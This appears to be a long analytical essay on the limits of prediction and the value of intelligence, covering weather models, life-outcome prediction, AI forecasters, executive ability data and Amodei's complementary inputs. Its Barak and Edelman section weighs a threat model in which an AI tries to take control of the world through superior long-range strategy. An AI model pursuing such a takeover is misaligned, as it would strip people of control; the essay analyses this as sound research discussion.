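Vonich and Hakim's experiment challenged the two-week limit. They used GraphCast, a machine-learning model that Google DeepMind trained on decades of past weather. They gave it the recorded state of the atmosphere at some moment in 2020 and compared its forecast for the following days with the actual weather. They then calculated how to adjust the starting state to make the forecast more accurate, and repeated the process many times. At first they matched two days of weather, then extended the period step by step.

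Researchers adjusted the starting state of weather forecasts for 732 starting times, two for every day of the year. This reduced the error at ten days by 86 percent on average, and by at least 77 percent in every case. In 61 cases, they adjusted the starting state to match the weather over 32 days. The forecasts of large-scale air pressure patterns remained useful for 27.5 days and detectably better than the unadjusted forecasts for 33 days.

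Nobody could have made these forecasts at the time, because the adjustments depended on knowing the weather that followed. Vonich and Hakim acknowledge this, and present the result as proof that starting states exist from which skilful long forecasts are possible. They argue that if the butterfly effect ruined every forecast after two weeks, no starting state should produce a skilful forecast a month ahead.

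The adjusted states may describe the atmosphere accurately, or they may contain errors that happen to cancel GraphCast's own. To distinguish these possibilities, Vonich and Hakim gave the adjusted states to Pangu-Weather, a different machine-learning model. The error in its four-day forecasts fell by 21 percent, compared with 62 percent for GraphCast. Part of the gap arose because Pangu-Weather could not use all of the adjusted information, but much of the improvement seems specific to GraphCast.

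A later paper by Vonich and Hakim, *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models* (2026), makes the result look weaker still. In an experiment with 36 starting dates, they left the starting state alone and adjusted GraphCast itself to fit the weather that followed. Over ten days this reduced the error by 76 percent, almost as much as the 79 percent from adjusting the starting state. So we can't tell from a better fit whether the starting state or the model was wrong. When they allowed a separate correction to the model for each day, the error fell by 87 percent.

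Vonich and Hakim then accepted a change to the starting state only if it improved Pangu-Weather's forecast as well as GraphCast's. Those changes alone reduced GraphCast's error by only 31 percent. They now say that possible overfitting (matching the chance details of one record instead of its causes) "raises uncertainty" about their original interpretation.

GraphCast may also be the wrong kind of model for testing the butterfly effect. It is chaotic, with small errors doubling about once a day, but those errors lack the explosive early growth that Lorenz described. *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade* (Chen, Oskarsson and colleagues, 2026) found that other machine-learning weather models also lack the rapid early growth of small-scale errors. Vonich and Hakim suggested that this might not be a defect, because small disturbances may have little effect on large weather patterns.

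Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, offer a different explanation. The data that train these models leave out small, fast processes, so the models learn the average effect of those processes but not how they amplify errors. To test this, they used a simple mathematical system in which 8 slow variables interact with 256 fast ones. Models trained only on widely spaced values of the slow variables forecast them well and showed no butterfly effect. Models trained on the full data showed rapid error growth much like the system's own, but their forecasts were about seven times worse.

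The same pattern appeared in Pangu-Weather, which has versions that step forward 24 hours or one hour at a time. The 24-hour version made skilful forecasts for 9.3 days. The one-hour version, which includes faster changes, had error growth closer to the butterfly effect and lost its skill after 2.0 days.

The two-week limit is less certain than textbooks once suggested, but nobody has shown how to beat it in advance. Hassanzadeh's results also suggest that a forecaster can gain more from ignoring the right details than from measuring everything. Intelligence might help greatly to identify those details, though forecasts would still reach only so far ahead.

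### Predicting how children's lives turn out

Heninger and Johnson think chaos in the brain probably makes some important human behaviour inherently unpredictable, though they describe the question as partly unsolved. Social scientists can measure how well they predict people's lives without knowing what causes their errors.

Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues organised the largest such test, the Fragile Families Challenge, and reported it in *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (2020). It used data from a long-running study of children born in large American cities around 2000. Researchers had interviewed the families at the child's birth and at ages 1, 3, 5 and 9, visited their homes and tested the children. The data covered 4,242 families, with 12,942 facts about each.

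The organisers also had information from age 15 that outside researchers had not yet seen. They chose six outcomes to predict, including the child's school grades, whether the family had been evicted, and whether the main caregiver had lost a job. Competitors received the outcomes for half the families and had to predict them for the rest. Because every team used the same data and the organisers kept the answers secret, nobody could get a good score by choosing a convenient measure or fitting a model to known answers.

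The organisers received valid entries from 160 teams, many of which used machine learning. They scored the entries with a measure called R²:

R² = 1 − (squared error of the predictions ÷ squared error of guessing the average for everyone)

On the R² scale, perfect predictions score 1 and guessing the average scores 0. The best entries scored about 0.2 for school grades and material hardship, and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. Because R² uses squared errors, a score of 0.2 means the typical error is only about 11 percent smaller than with guessing the average. If guessing the average grade was typically off by 0.70 points, the best model would be off by about 0.63. A score of 0.05 means the typical error is less than 3 percent smaller.

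For comparison, the organisers built a standard statistical model with just four facts: the mother's race or ethnicity, education and marital status at the birth, and the same outcome, or a similar one, when the child was nine. The best entries were only somewhat better than this model, and many were worse.

The teams' different methods also gave similar predictions. Even the two most different entries were closer to each other than the best entry was to the actual outcomes. Every team predicted most families well and missed the same few, usually those with unusual outcomes. Salganik and colleagues conclude that the errors depended much more on the family than on the method.

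This suggests that a far more intelligent analyst would have gained little from the same file, though the teams may have shared blind spots because they used similar tools. An analyst with better data might do much better, so the result doesn't show that the children's lives were inherently unpredictable. The organisers had removed genetic and geographic information to protect privacy, and the background file couldn't include accidents or lucky meetings after the age of nine. Salganik and his colleagues also warn that predictability may differ for other outcomes, periods and groups of people.

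### When simple rules beat elaborate models

A model with four facts could beat one with thousands because the competitors had outcomes for only about 2,100 families, far fewer than the number of facts about each. With so many facts, some will match the outcomes by chance. An elaborate model can fit these chance matches, which then fail to appear in new families. A simple model has more bias because it leaves things out, but less variance because it has fewer numbers to estimate.

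Investment is a well-known example. An investor could calculate the best mix of shares if she knew their expected returns and how they move together, but she has to estimate these from past prices. The economists Victor DeMiguel, Lorenzo Garlappi and Raman Uppal (2009) compared methods that rely on such estimates with splitting the money equally among all the available investments, and found that none of the methods consistently did better than the equal split.

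For example, suppose a share's yearly return typically varies by 20 percentage points around its long-run average, while the long-run averages of different shares typically differ from the overall mean by only 2 points. With *n* years of records, the investor's estimate of a share's long-run average will typically be off by 20/√*n* points, which is 6.3 points after ten years. If she simply assumed that all the shares were equally good, she would typically be off by only 2 points. She would need 100 years of records to match that accuracy, and by then the companies would probably have changed.

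A cleverer investor could combine the two methods. With ten years of data, the best combination gives a weight of about 9 percent to a share's own record and the rest to the overall average, which would reduce her typical error from 2 points to about 1.9. Even perfect reasoning would therefore beat the simple rule only slightly, because the data contain so little information.

The advantage shifts to elaborate methods when data are plentiful. GraphCast learned from decades of worldwide weather records, and AlphaFold learned from many measured protein shapes. An elaborate method that fails with data on 2,000 families might succeed with data on 200 million. A capable agent should therefore choose its method according to the data, and sometimes the best choice will be a rule that anyone could follow.

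### Forecasting tournaments

Forecasting tournaments test judgement on less tidy questions, such as whether a government will fall or a law will pass by a certain date. Competitors give probabilities, and the organisers score them once the answers are known. One common score, where lower is better, is the squared difference between the stated probability and the result, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't.

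The psychologist Philip Tetlock has run large forecasting tournaments and studied the best competitors, known as superforecasters. In *Superforecasting* (2015), he and the journalist Dan Gardner advise forecasters to work on questions of middling difficulty, where effort is most likely to improve their predictions. Simple rules are enough to answer the easiest questions, and nobody can do much better than guess at the hardest.

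The scoring rule illustrates their advice. The best forecast for a fair coin toss is 50 percent, which always scores 0.25, so research can't help. Nearly everyone scores almost 0 on whether the sun will rise tomorrow. Research does help on a set of questions where careful work could show that each event has an 80 percent chance. Someone who does no research and says 50 percent scores 0.25 on these questions, while someone who says 80 percent averages 0.8 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.64, or 0.16.

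On such questions, skilled forecasters can predict much further ahead. Barbara Mellers and her colleagues found in 2015 that superforecasters could tell which events would happen 300 days ahead as reliably as regular forecasters could 60 days ahead, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. If chaos had been the main obstacle, with errors growing at a steady rate, predicting five times as far ahead would have required an enormous improvement in precision. More likely, the regular forecasters were far from the limit of what anyone could know.

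Forecasting tournaments also usually let forecasters revise their probabilities as news arrives. Investors and generals can often adjust their decisions in a similar way, by keeping some money or troops in reserve until the situation is clearer.

### AI systems against human forecasters

AI systems have caught up with the best human forecasters faster than many people expected. In February 2026, the forecasting platform Metaculus (2026) launched an ongoing comparison of AI systems with people. Its professional forecasters were still ahead, but it projected that AI would pass them by mid-2027. In July, the Forecasting Research Institute announced that AI systems had probably matched superforecasters on its own set of questions.

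On 5 September, an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time. Hundreds of competitors had spent the summer forecasting a wide range of events. Hindustan Times reported that AI systems also took second and fifth place, while people took third and fourth. These AI systems use ordinary language models along with other tools. Some use models from several companies, with each model researching a different part of a question before they debate the answer.

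In *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), a human forecaster who works with Preseen, an AI forecasting company, warned against reading too much into such tournaments, which he compared to exhibition matches. He also explained that parity on the Institute's questions means that the scores of AI systems and skilled people are statistically indistinguishable, not exactly equal.

He credits the machines' success mainly to speed and thoroughness. An AI can do a week of his research in half an hour. Preseen's system read election results in Amharic from official Ethiopian documents to answer one question, and followed Vatican newsletters for news of the Pope's travels to answer another. He still thinks AI judgement is generally worse than human judgement, but he now believes judgement matters less in forecasting than he once thought, because people often use it in place of analysis they have no time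 to do. The systems also make mistakes with probability and are sometimes overconfident, as people are.

This is good evidence that an AI can match excellent human forecasters without matching them in every ability. It is weaker evidence about how far prediction can improve. If AI systems soon become much more accurate than superforecasters, people were not close to the limit on these questions. If the systems still only match superforecasters as they become more capable in other ways, the questions may leave little room for improvement.

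Reports of profits are harder to judge. One of Preseen's developers turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months on Kalshi, a market where people bet on future events. That is almost 16 doublings, and someone who staked everything on each of 16 fair coin tosses would have about a 1 in 65,000 chance of doing as well. Millions of people use such markets, so a few could get similar results by luck. The newspaper reported this case because it was exceptional, and Preseen did not make the top five in the summer cup. FutureSearch, the company that came fifth, had gained a more ordinary 6 percent on $100,000 since June.

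Traders' profits may also shrink as more of them use AI. In Hürriyet Daily News' *Startups are betting on AI to predict the future*, Preseen's other founder predicts that AI forecasting systems will soon dominate the betting markets, leaving little for ordinary investors. When every serious trader has an equally good forecasting system, prices will already reflect the forecasts.

People making decisions usually need forecasts of what would happen under each of their options. A government considering a new policy, for example, wants to know what would happen if it adopted the policy and what would happen if it didn't. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* calls these forecasts conditional, and reports that AI systems did significantly worse on them than on ordinary questions when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year earlier. Experts at the Institute expected gradual improvement,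 but thought AI systems were still worse at these questions than the top superforecasters.

Even an accurate conditional forecast can mislead. Suppose voters tend to vote out a government when they sense a recession coming. Recessions would then be more common after the opposition wins, even if the opposition's policies did nothing to cause them. If a forecaster correctly predicted a higher chance of recession after an opposition victory, a voter could wrongly conclude that voting for the government would prevent one. To advise the voter well, an AI would have to estimate what the victory itself would change. Forecasting tournaments can't easily score that estimate, because only one of the two governments takes office and nobody sees what the other would have done.

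## Long-range strategy and leadership

The head of a company or government often has to choose a plan years before anyone can see whether it works. In *AI will change the world, but won't take it over* (2022), the computer scientists Barak and Edelman argued that greater cognitive ability helps least with such decisions. They expect AI to surpass people at programming, hacking, marketing and parts of science. But they doubt this would make AI systems the natural leaders of companies or countries, because they think the world is too unpredictable to reward very elaborate plans.

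### Two firms

Barak and Edelman call a goal short-term if other people can judge the result as soon as the work ends, as they can with a computer program. Designing a bridge counts as short-term work, even though the bridge has to last for decades, because engineers can test the design before anyone builds it. Raising a company's value over ten years is a long-term goal because nobody can confidently assess the strategy until the company has tried it.

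Their first premise is that skill at processing information helps less as the horizon lengthens. An expert with a sophisticated model may predict next month's sales much better than a simple rule does, but the two may predict sales ten years ahead equally well, just as detailed weather forecasts eventually lose their advantage over historical averages.

The second premise is that people can get help from AI systems that have only short-term goals. Someone competing with a powerful AI could use other AIs to write software, find security flaws or simulate the effects of a decision.

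Barak and Edelman then imagine two firms. One has a human chief executive with AI engineers and advisers, and the other consists entirely of AI. Their engineers are equally good, so the all-AI firm gains only what its chief executive adds through better long-range strategy, which is very little if the first premise is right. They apply the same reasoning to an AI that tries to take control of the world. It would have to defeat people with powerful AI tools, so it could win only if long-range planning gave it an overwhelming advantage.

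An AI adviser might recommend selling a product at a loss to win customers, and managers could check whether the company's market share was rising. An AI chief executive would improve on the adviser only if it found successful strategies that it couldn't justify in this way. Barak and Edelman compare such a strategy to sacrificing a queen in chess, where the only justification may be a huge tree of possible moves and replies. The company's directors would have to follow the AI for years without knowing why. Barak and Edelman doubt that directors would do this, or that such strategies would work well outside a game.

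Chess also provides an argument against them. They mention in a footnote that teams of a person and a program could beat programs alone in the 1990s and 2000s, but that the person has presumably become unnecessary since. Business is less predictable than chess, so a human executive might remain useful for longer. But she could slow her firm down. Suppose waiting for her decisions holds her firm's growth to 10 percent a year, while the all-AI firm grows by 12 percent. If they start at the same size, the all-AI firm will be 43 percent larger after twenty years, even if its chief executive looks no further ahead than she does.

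One reader of the essay objected that an AI needs to find only one elaborate strategy that works. This objection is stronger for seizing power, which might have to succeed only once, than for running a business. But the AI would also have to recognise the successful strategy among thousands of plausible ones, and Barak and Edelman's first premise is that nobody can predict far enough ahead to do that.

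Another reader questioned how Barak and Edelman sort jobs into short-range and long-range. The reader said that scientists often have long-term goals and gave the example of the Poincaré conjecture, a problem about three-dimensional spaces. The mathematician Richard Hamilton outlined a way to prove it before anyone knew whether his approach would work, and Grigori Perelman later turned it into a proof. Many companies, by contrast, concentrate on the next quarter, and many politicians on the next election. This objection also affects Barak and Edelman's main evidence, which compares the test scores of people in the two groups of jobs.

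### Swedish politicians, executives and doctors

The scores come from *Who Becomes a Politician?* (Dal Bó, Finan and colleagues, 2017), which linked Swedish records of occupations and earnings to military tests. Sweden had compulsory military service for men, and about 90 percent of those born between 1951 and 1980 took the tests, usually at 18. A written test gave each man a cognitive score from 1 to 9, with an average of about 5 and a standard deviation of about 2. About two-thirds of people are within one standard deviation of the average. Psychologists then interviewed the men who had scored at least 5 and gave them a leadership score for qualities such as social maturity and emotional stability.

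These are the averages for some prominent occupations in 2011:

| Occupation | Cognitive score | Standard deviations above average | Leadership score | Years of schooling | Yearly earnings (thousands of kronor) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chief executives, 10–24 employees | 5.8 | 0.4 | 6.1 | 13.6 | 676 |
| Chief executives, 25–249 employees | 6.2 | 0.6 | 6.4 | 14.2 | 1,046 |
| Chief executives, 250 or more employees | 6.7 | 0.85 | 6.8 | 15.4 | 1,926 |
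| Mayors | 6.2 | 0.6 | 6.4 | 13.9 | 679 |
| Members of parliament | 6.4 | 0.7 | 6.6 | 14.8 | 802 |
| Doctors | 7.4 | 1.2 | 6.5 | 17.1 | 640 |
| Lawyers and judges | 6.8 | 0.9 | 6.5 | 17.0 | 568 |
| Academic economists | 7.0 | 1.0 | 5.9 | 20.4 | 530 |

Barak and Edelman point out that pay is inversely related to cognitive ability. Doctors have the highest cognitive scores but earn only a third as much as the heads of large firms. They argue that if leadership depended mainly on skill at processing information, leaders would come from the top 0.1 percent of the population in cognitive ability, about three standard deviations above average. Actual leaders score well below that.

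Leadership scores are highest among the heads of large firms and much lower among economists. Dal Bó and colleagues conclude that academics are clever but lack leadership, while politicians and executives are slightly less clever but better at leading. The gap in cognitive scores between politicians and the heads of large firms is less certain than it looks, because members of parliament averaged 6.7 on the cognitive test across six elections from 1991 to 2010, the same as the heads of large firms in 2011.

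Within a single career, however, people in higher positions tend to score higher on cognitive tests. In the same six elections, unsuccessful candidates for local councils averaged 5.6 on the cognitive test, successful ones 6.0, and mayors 6.4. Chief executives' scores also rise with the size of the firm. If larger organisations need longer plans that affect more people, cognitive ability seems to matter more for longer-range planning, which is the opposite of what Barak and Edelman infer from comparing careers.

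Elected politicians had higher cognitive scores than their own siblings. This gap was 70 percent as large as the gap between politicians and the population, so family advantages don't explain most of the difference. Parties also tended to put more able candidates higher on their lists, and they seemed to do so more strongly where elections were close.

The high scores of doctors and economists may also reflect how people enter those professions. Years of schooling correlated at 0.51 with cognitive scores in the Swedish population, and the highest-scoring occupations in the table also have the most schooling. Doctors have to pass years of exams to qualify, but candidates for parliament don't have to pass any. We therefore can't tell from these averages whether treating patients requires more cognitive ability than governing.

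### Chief executives of large companies

*Are CEOs born leaders?*, by Adams, Keloharju and Knüpfer, used the same military tests to study chief executives more closely. It covered 1.3 million Swedish men, about 26,000 of whom ran a company at some point between 2004 and 2010. It counted a company as large if its assets exceeded 10 billion kronor, or about $1.3 billion.

The median head of a large company had a higher cognitive score than 83 percent of men. He scored higher than 92 percent on the psychologists' interview and was taller than 74 percent. The researchers combined the three traits, weighting each by how well it predicted that a man would become a chief executive. The interview score received 58 percent of the weight, cognitive ability 31 percent and height 12 percent. The median head of a large company had a higher combined score than 95 percent of men.

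The traits were far from enough to get someone the job. More than 60,000 men in the data had a better combination of these traits than the median large-company chief executive. Many may not have wanted to run a company, but a third of the whole group worked as managers. For each head of a large company, there were more than 100 such managers in lower positions.

Chief executives' pay rose steadily with all three traits, but together the traits explained only about 9 percent of the variation in pay and 7 percent of the variation in company size. Adams and colleagues suggest that experience, useful contacts or a lucky early job may explain some of the rest.

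Economists explain that large companies pay so much for executives who are only modestly more able because a small improvement is worth more in a larger company. Suppose a slightly better chief executive would raise a company's value by 0.1 percent. She would be worth an extra $1 million to a company worth $1 billion, but an extra $100 million to one worth $100 billion, so large companies would outbid small ones for her. High pay can therefore reflect the size of the company more than differences in ability. Doctors are cleverer than executives and earn less, but that is little evidence either way about whether ability matters in an executive.

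### Why leaders need not be the cleverest people

AI Impacts replied to Barak and Edelman that a trade-off between cognitive ability and other qualities could explain the Swedish data. Suppose a company is choosing between two candidates. One is two standard deviations above average in cognitive ability and average in charisma. The other is one standard deviation above average in ability and two in charisma. If the directors value the two qualities equally, they will choose the second candidate, even though they care about ability and the first is cleverer. A medical school that admits students by exam results would choose the first.

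The scores of leaders would be moderate even if ability and charisma were unrelated. Imagine an index that combines everything that helps a person reach a top position, including ability, charisma, ambition, contacts and luck. Suppose that the top one person in 1,000 on this index becomes a leader. If the index and ability both follow the usual bell curve, the leaders' expected ability is:

average ability of leaders = *r* × average index of leaders

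Here *r* is the correlation between ability and the index, and both averages are in standard deviations above the population average. The top one in 1,000 on a bell curve average 3.37, so different correlations would give these results:

| Correlation of ability with the index | Average ability of leaders |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 |
| 0.17 | +0.57 |
| 0.25 | +0.84 |
| 0.34 | +1.14 |
| 0.50 | +1.68 |
| 1 | +3.37 |

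Barak and Edelman's expectation that leaders would be three standard deviations above average holds only in the last row, where ability alone determines who becomes a leader. A correlation of 0.25 produces an average of 0.84 standard deviations, almost exactly the score of chief executives of large firms in Sweden. That correlation is also realistic, since cognitive scores among Swedish men correlated at 0.34 with leadership scores and at 0.17 with a measure of earning power that allowed for age, education and type of work.

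Even a correlation of 0.25 would give very able people a large advantage. In this model, someone two standard deviations above average in ability is about five times as likely to become a leader as someone of average ability. About 17 percent of leaders would come from the top 4 percent in ability, and Adams and colleagues found the same share among the heads of large companies.

This match shows that moderate scores don't imply that ability hardly matters. It doesn't prove that the true correlation is 0.25, because a correlation of about 0.32 would give the same average ability if leaders were the top one in 100 on the index instead.

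The model also concerns who gets the job, and a quality that helps people get a job may not help them do it well. Barak and Edelman argue that if cleverer executives ran companies much better, companies that pay executives so highly would already be hiring them. This is plausible only if directors can recognise which executives made good decisions. Barak and Edelman also say that judging chief executives is controversial, and that success and failure can be hard to tell apart even in hindsight.

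Adams and colleagues looked for executives' effects on companies by following those who moved between firms. Executives differed consistently in how they managed, for example in how much their companies borrowed, but their traits at 18 explained only 2 or 3 percent of these differences. If anything, companies run by executives with higher cognitive scores had slightly lower operating profits. This may be because struggling companies make more effort to hire able executives. The evidence therefore doesn't establish whether cleverer executives make better strategic decisions.

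The Swedish evidence reveals even less about an AI chief executive. Barak and Edelman treat intelligence scores as a rough human equivalent of AI's main advantage, which they take to be processing large amounts of information quickly. But an AI might read every contract, email and customer complaint in a large company every night. The Swedish scores measure differences among people, none of whom could do anything like this.

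AI Impacts accepts that unpredictability reduces the benefit of extra intelligence, but denies that it reduces the skill needed to do as well as possible. It adds that people are bad at many things that do not seem inherently unpredictable. It argues that Barak and Edelman give a reason to expect a smaller gap between an AI and a person with AI tools, but do not show that the gap is close to zero. That seems right, though the size of the gap is still an open question.

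### Do top earners stop getting cleverer?

Studies of earnings are relevant because people who set strategy are often among the best paid. If cognitive ability stopped mattering in such jobs, the highest earners might be no cleverer than people who earn somewhat less. *The plateauing of cognitive ability among top earners* (Keuschnigg, van de Rijt and Bol, 2023) reports this pattern among 59,000 Swedish men. Average ability rose with wages up to about €60,000 a year, then levelled off at one standard deviation above the population average. The top 1 percent scored slightly lower than the men just below them in earnings.

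Linköping University (2023) similarly reported that differences in occupational prestige among accountants, doctors, professors, judges and members of parliament were unrelated to their cognitive ability. One of the researchers suggested that luck and social background probably play a major role at the top, according to the University of Amsterdam (2023). The university also noted that the study covered only men in one country and did not consider other kinds of ability.

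The economist Terviö repeated the analysis with Finnish data in *On the Shape of the Ability-Earnings Relation* (2023). Finland also tested its conscripts, and he had test results for 336,000 men, along with their earnings from ages 35 to 45. The Finnish and Swedish results looked very similar for the bottom 90 percent of earners. Above that, the Swedish line flattened while the Finnish one became steeper.

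In Finland, men at the 90th percentile of earnings averaged about the 68th percentile in cognitive ability, and men in the top 1 percent averaged about the 80th. Of these top earners, 29 percent had the highest of the nine possible test scores. In Sweden, the share with the highest score fell steeply among the top 3 percent of earners.

In the Finnish wage data, the highest wages are all recorded as a single lower figure, but this would tend to hide a rise at the top, not create one. Terviö called the difference between the two countries a mystery.

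Terviö then worked with Bernt Bratsberg and Ole Rogeberg on a larger study that added Norway and used data on more than 350,000 men in each country. The economist Tyler Cowen (2024) quoted the results in *IQ matters more at the very top*, a post on his blog Marginal Revolution. The pattern was the same in Norway as in Finland. The top 1 percent of earners scored one standard deviation higher than men with middling earnings, who scored only half a standard deviation higher than the bottom 1 percent. Some men with high scores earned very little, but almost no men with the lowest scores were among the top earners.

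The plateau may therefore be peculiar to Sweden or to how researchers analysed the Swedish data. Even if it is real, it doesn't mean that greater ability stops helping. Keuschnigg's team calculated people's average ability at each level of earnings. To learn whether ability raises earnings, we need to compare people's earnings at each level of ability. When Terviö did this in Finland, earnings rose with ability across the whole range, and fastest near the top.

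The benefits of ability could level off without further ability doing harm. Adams and colleagues looked for a point at which more ability became harmful among chief executives by dividing the men with the highest cognitive scores into groups of about 1 percent of the population each. Pay kept rising roughly in line with ability, with no sign that exceptional intelligence was a handicap. Data from four long-running studies, which together followed 48,558 people in the United States and Britain, show a similar pattern for education, work, health and social life. Higher ability in youth usually went with better results later or made almost no difference, and there was hardly any sign of a harmful threshold.

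Some research suggests that people give the highest ratings to leaders who are cleverer than average but not extremely clever. Being extremely clever could therefore make a leader less popular without making her plans any worse.

### AI agents since 2022

Barak and Edelman also made predictions about how companies would train AI. They thought reinforcement learning, which rewards a system for good results, would work poorly on long tasks. If a task takes many steps and a mistake at any of them can ruin it, the system will rarely succeed by chance, so it will have few successes to learn from. With a 1 percent chance of a fatal mistake at each step, a system would complete 37 percent of tasks with 100 steps, but only about one in 23,000 tasks with 1,000 steps.

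This difficulty is less severe for a system that already makes few mistakes. If the chance of a fatal mistake at each step falls to 0.1 percent, the system completes 37 percent of 1,000-step tasks. A system that first learns from human examples, or can notice and undo its own mistakes, may therefore succeed often enough to learn from much longer tasks.

Companies now use reinforcement learning to train language models, such as DeepSeek R1, to solve mathematical problems and write software. In 2022, as Barak and Edelman wrote, the method had achieved little outside games and other simple settings. The newer tasks are mostly ones whose results a computer can check, which fits Barak and Edelman's expectation that AI would improve fastest where its work can be graded quickly.

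They also expected AI systems to learn most of what they know before starting a job. They estimated that an average worker takes in about 2 million tokens of text and speech a year, while a future AI might train on a trillion. They equated this with 5 million years of a worker's reading and listening, but the correct figure is 500,000. Their point still holds, because either figure is far longer than any career. However, training on more text doesn't necessarily teach an AI what an executive learns on the job, such as which of her managers exaggerate their results.

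The change in training methods weakens another of their premises, that the most useful AI systems would have only short-term goals. They gave the example of GPT-3, an early language model that learned to predict one token at a time. Once a text has repeated the word "blah" ten times, the next word is very easy to predict. A model trained to maximize its total score might therefore start writing "blah", because excellent scores on later words would make up for poor scores on the first few. GPT-3 does not do this, because its training rewarded each prediction separately.

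By the same reasoning, a system rewarded only at the end of a long task has a reason to accept early setbacks that improve the final result. For example, it may spend the first hour organising its files because this makes its program more likely to work six hours later. That is still far from a plan to gain power over many years, and the system's goal may not last beyond the task. But as companies train AI systems on longer tasks, Barak and Edelman's argument gives less reason to expect short-term goals.

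Researchers often measure AI agents' progress by time horizon. They time skilled people on a range of tasks, then find the length of task that an agent completes half the time. An agent with a two-hour horizon succeeds about half the time at tasks that take a person two hours, however long the agent takes. The time horizons of leading models have grown from minutes in early 2023 to hours, so Barak and Edelman's exponential decline has not kept AI agents to very short tasks.

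Time horizons do not measure long-range strategy, however. If an agent's horizon doubled eight times from eight hours, it would reach 2,048 hours, or about a year of full-time work. The agent might be able to write a program that would take a person a year. But a chief executive might spend one afternoon deciding which product her company should develop, then wait ten years to learn whether she was right. Measured by working time, her decision is a short task. The usual test tasks also have clear goals and results that researchers can check soon afterwards, and they seldom include competitors who change their plans in response.

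Tests in which a model runs a simulated business for a year come closer to measuring long-range strategy, and newer models have generally done better at them. But the designers decide how customers and suppliers behave. Developers can also restart the simulation as often as they like, while a real company can't go back and try another strategy.

So far, AI systems seem to be better at engineering than at strategy, as Barak and Edelman predicted. For example, the agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested were much better at engineering than at research judgement. One possible explanation is that the world is too unpredictable for better strategic thinking to gain much, in which case the gap should persist however companies train their models. Another is that AI is weaker at strategy only because strategic decisions are so hard to grade, in which case better simulations, or records of many companies'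 decisions and results, could close the gap.

A direct test would compare companies run by AI with companies run by people, where both have the same AI engineers and advisers. It would need to be very large because so much else affects a company's results. Suppose the values of similar companies typically differ by 50 percentage points after five years, and an AI chief executive adds 10 points on average. Researchers would need about 400 companies of each kind to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference.

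## Experiments, data and other inputs that thinking cannot replace

However quickly an AI planned a comparison between companies run by people and companies run by AI, it would need hundreds of companies and would have to wait five years for the results. The companies and the time are complementary inputs, meaning things besides thinking that are needed to get a result.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, applied this idea to AI in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024). In his example, an air force with 50 planes and 40 pilots can fly ten more planes if it hires ten more pilots, but hiring another ten after that adds none. Amodei thinks we should ask about the marginal returns to intelligence in the same way, by asking how much being smarter would help with a given task and how soon.

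Amodei imagines millions of copies of an AI much more capable than today's. It is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and works at 10 to 100 times human speed. He disagrees both with people who expect such a system to transform the world within days and with people who expect it to add very little.

### Five limiting factors

Amodei lists five factors that could hold AI back, including the speed of the outside world. Cells and animals take a certain time to grow, and an experiment on them takes at least as long. He thinks AI might double the human lifespan within five to ten years, but that people might not know it by then, because a study that short can't show that anyone will live to 150.

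A shortage of data can also make extra intelligence useless. Particle physicists have invented many ingenious theories but have too little data from particle accelerators to choose between them. Amodei doubts that superintelligent physicists would do drastically better, except perhaps by getting a bigger accelerator built sooner.

The third factor is intrinsic complexity, such as the chaotic motion of three stars that pull on one another.

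People also impose constraints through laws, habits and government decisions. Supersonic airliners worked, but Amodei cites supersonic flight as a technology whose impact has been reduced by regulation or misplaced fear. Finally, nothing can break the laws of physics. A radio signal takes at least three minutes to travel between Earth and Mars, so even the cleverest person steering a rover there must wait at least six minutes to see the effect of a command.

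Apart from the laws of physics, most of these limits can loosen over time. Biologists might learn to do in a dish what now requires live animals, and physicists might build a bigger accelerator. Amodei therefore expects other inputs to severely limit what intelligence can achieve at first, but less so as it is used to work around them.

### The shopping trip

Yudkowsky and Soares accept that fast thinkers would have to wait for slow events. In *Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, a page from the online supplement to their book, they imagine a three-hour shopping trip with two hours of travel on horseback and one hour in the shop. A car ten times as fast as the horse cuts the travel to 0.2 hours and the whole trip to 1.2 hours, which makes the trip only 2.5 times as fast. Even instant travel would leave the hour in the shop, so a faster vehicle can never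 make the trip more than three times as fast.

The general formula is:

overall speed-up = 1 ÷ (1 − *p* + *p*/*s*)

Here *p* is the share of the original time that gets faster, and *s* is how many times faster it gets. As *s* grows without limit, the speed-up approaches a ceiling of 1 ÷ (1 − *p*). Computer scientists call this Amdahl's Law and use it to work out how much a faster part speeds up a whole program. It gives these results:

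| Share of the time that gets faster | That part 10 times faster | That part 1,000 times faster | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 67% | 2.5 | 3.0 | 3 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 9.9 | 10 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 91 | 100 |

As an AI's thinking speeds up, the time a project takes soon depends more on how much of the work is thinking than on how fast the AI thinks. If half of a project's time goes to thinking and the other half can't be shortened, an AI that thinks ten times as fast as a person cuts the total by 45%, and one that thinks 1,000 times as fast cuts it by just under 50%.

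Design can take up only a small part of the time needed to deliver a new product. Scientists at Moderna designed their COVID-19 vaccine in about two days in January 2020, but American regulators did not authorise it until December. A designer who worked 1,000 times as fast would have brought the vaccine forward by less than two days. Amodei argues that regulators should have approved such vaccines in about two months, which would have saved far more time than faster design.

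### Can biology go ten times faster?

Amodei nevertheless guesses that AI could speed up biology at least tenfold, making 50 to 100 years of progress in five to ten. He thinks that most major discoveries don't depend on one another, so researchers could work on hundreds of projects at once. Each project might take nearly as long as before, because some steps can't go faster, but many more would finish every year.

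Amodei estimates that biologists make about one major discovery a year and that these discoveries drive more than half of the field's progress. Most are new ways to measure or alter living things. The same few researchers often make several of them, which suggests that the discoveries take skill rather than luck. Many could also have come sooner. In his example, scientists had known about CRISPR, part of the bacterial immune system, since the 1980s but took another 25 years to realise that it could edit genes.

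The CRISPR example is weaker than it looks, because part of the delay came from a lack of data rather than a lack of intelligence. Biologists noticed the repeated DNA sequences in 1987 but did not know that they belonged to an immune system. The main clue came in 2005, after gene databases had grown large enough for biologists to see that some of the DNA came from viruses. Repeated success is also not purely a sign of skill, since researchers who make one major discovery usually get more money, staff and equipment for the next.

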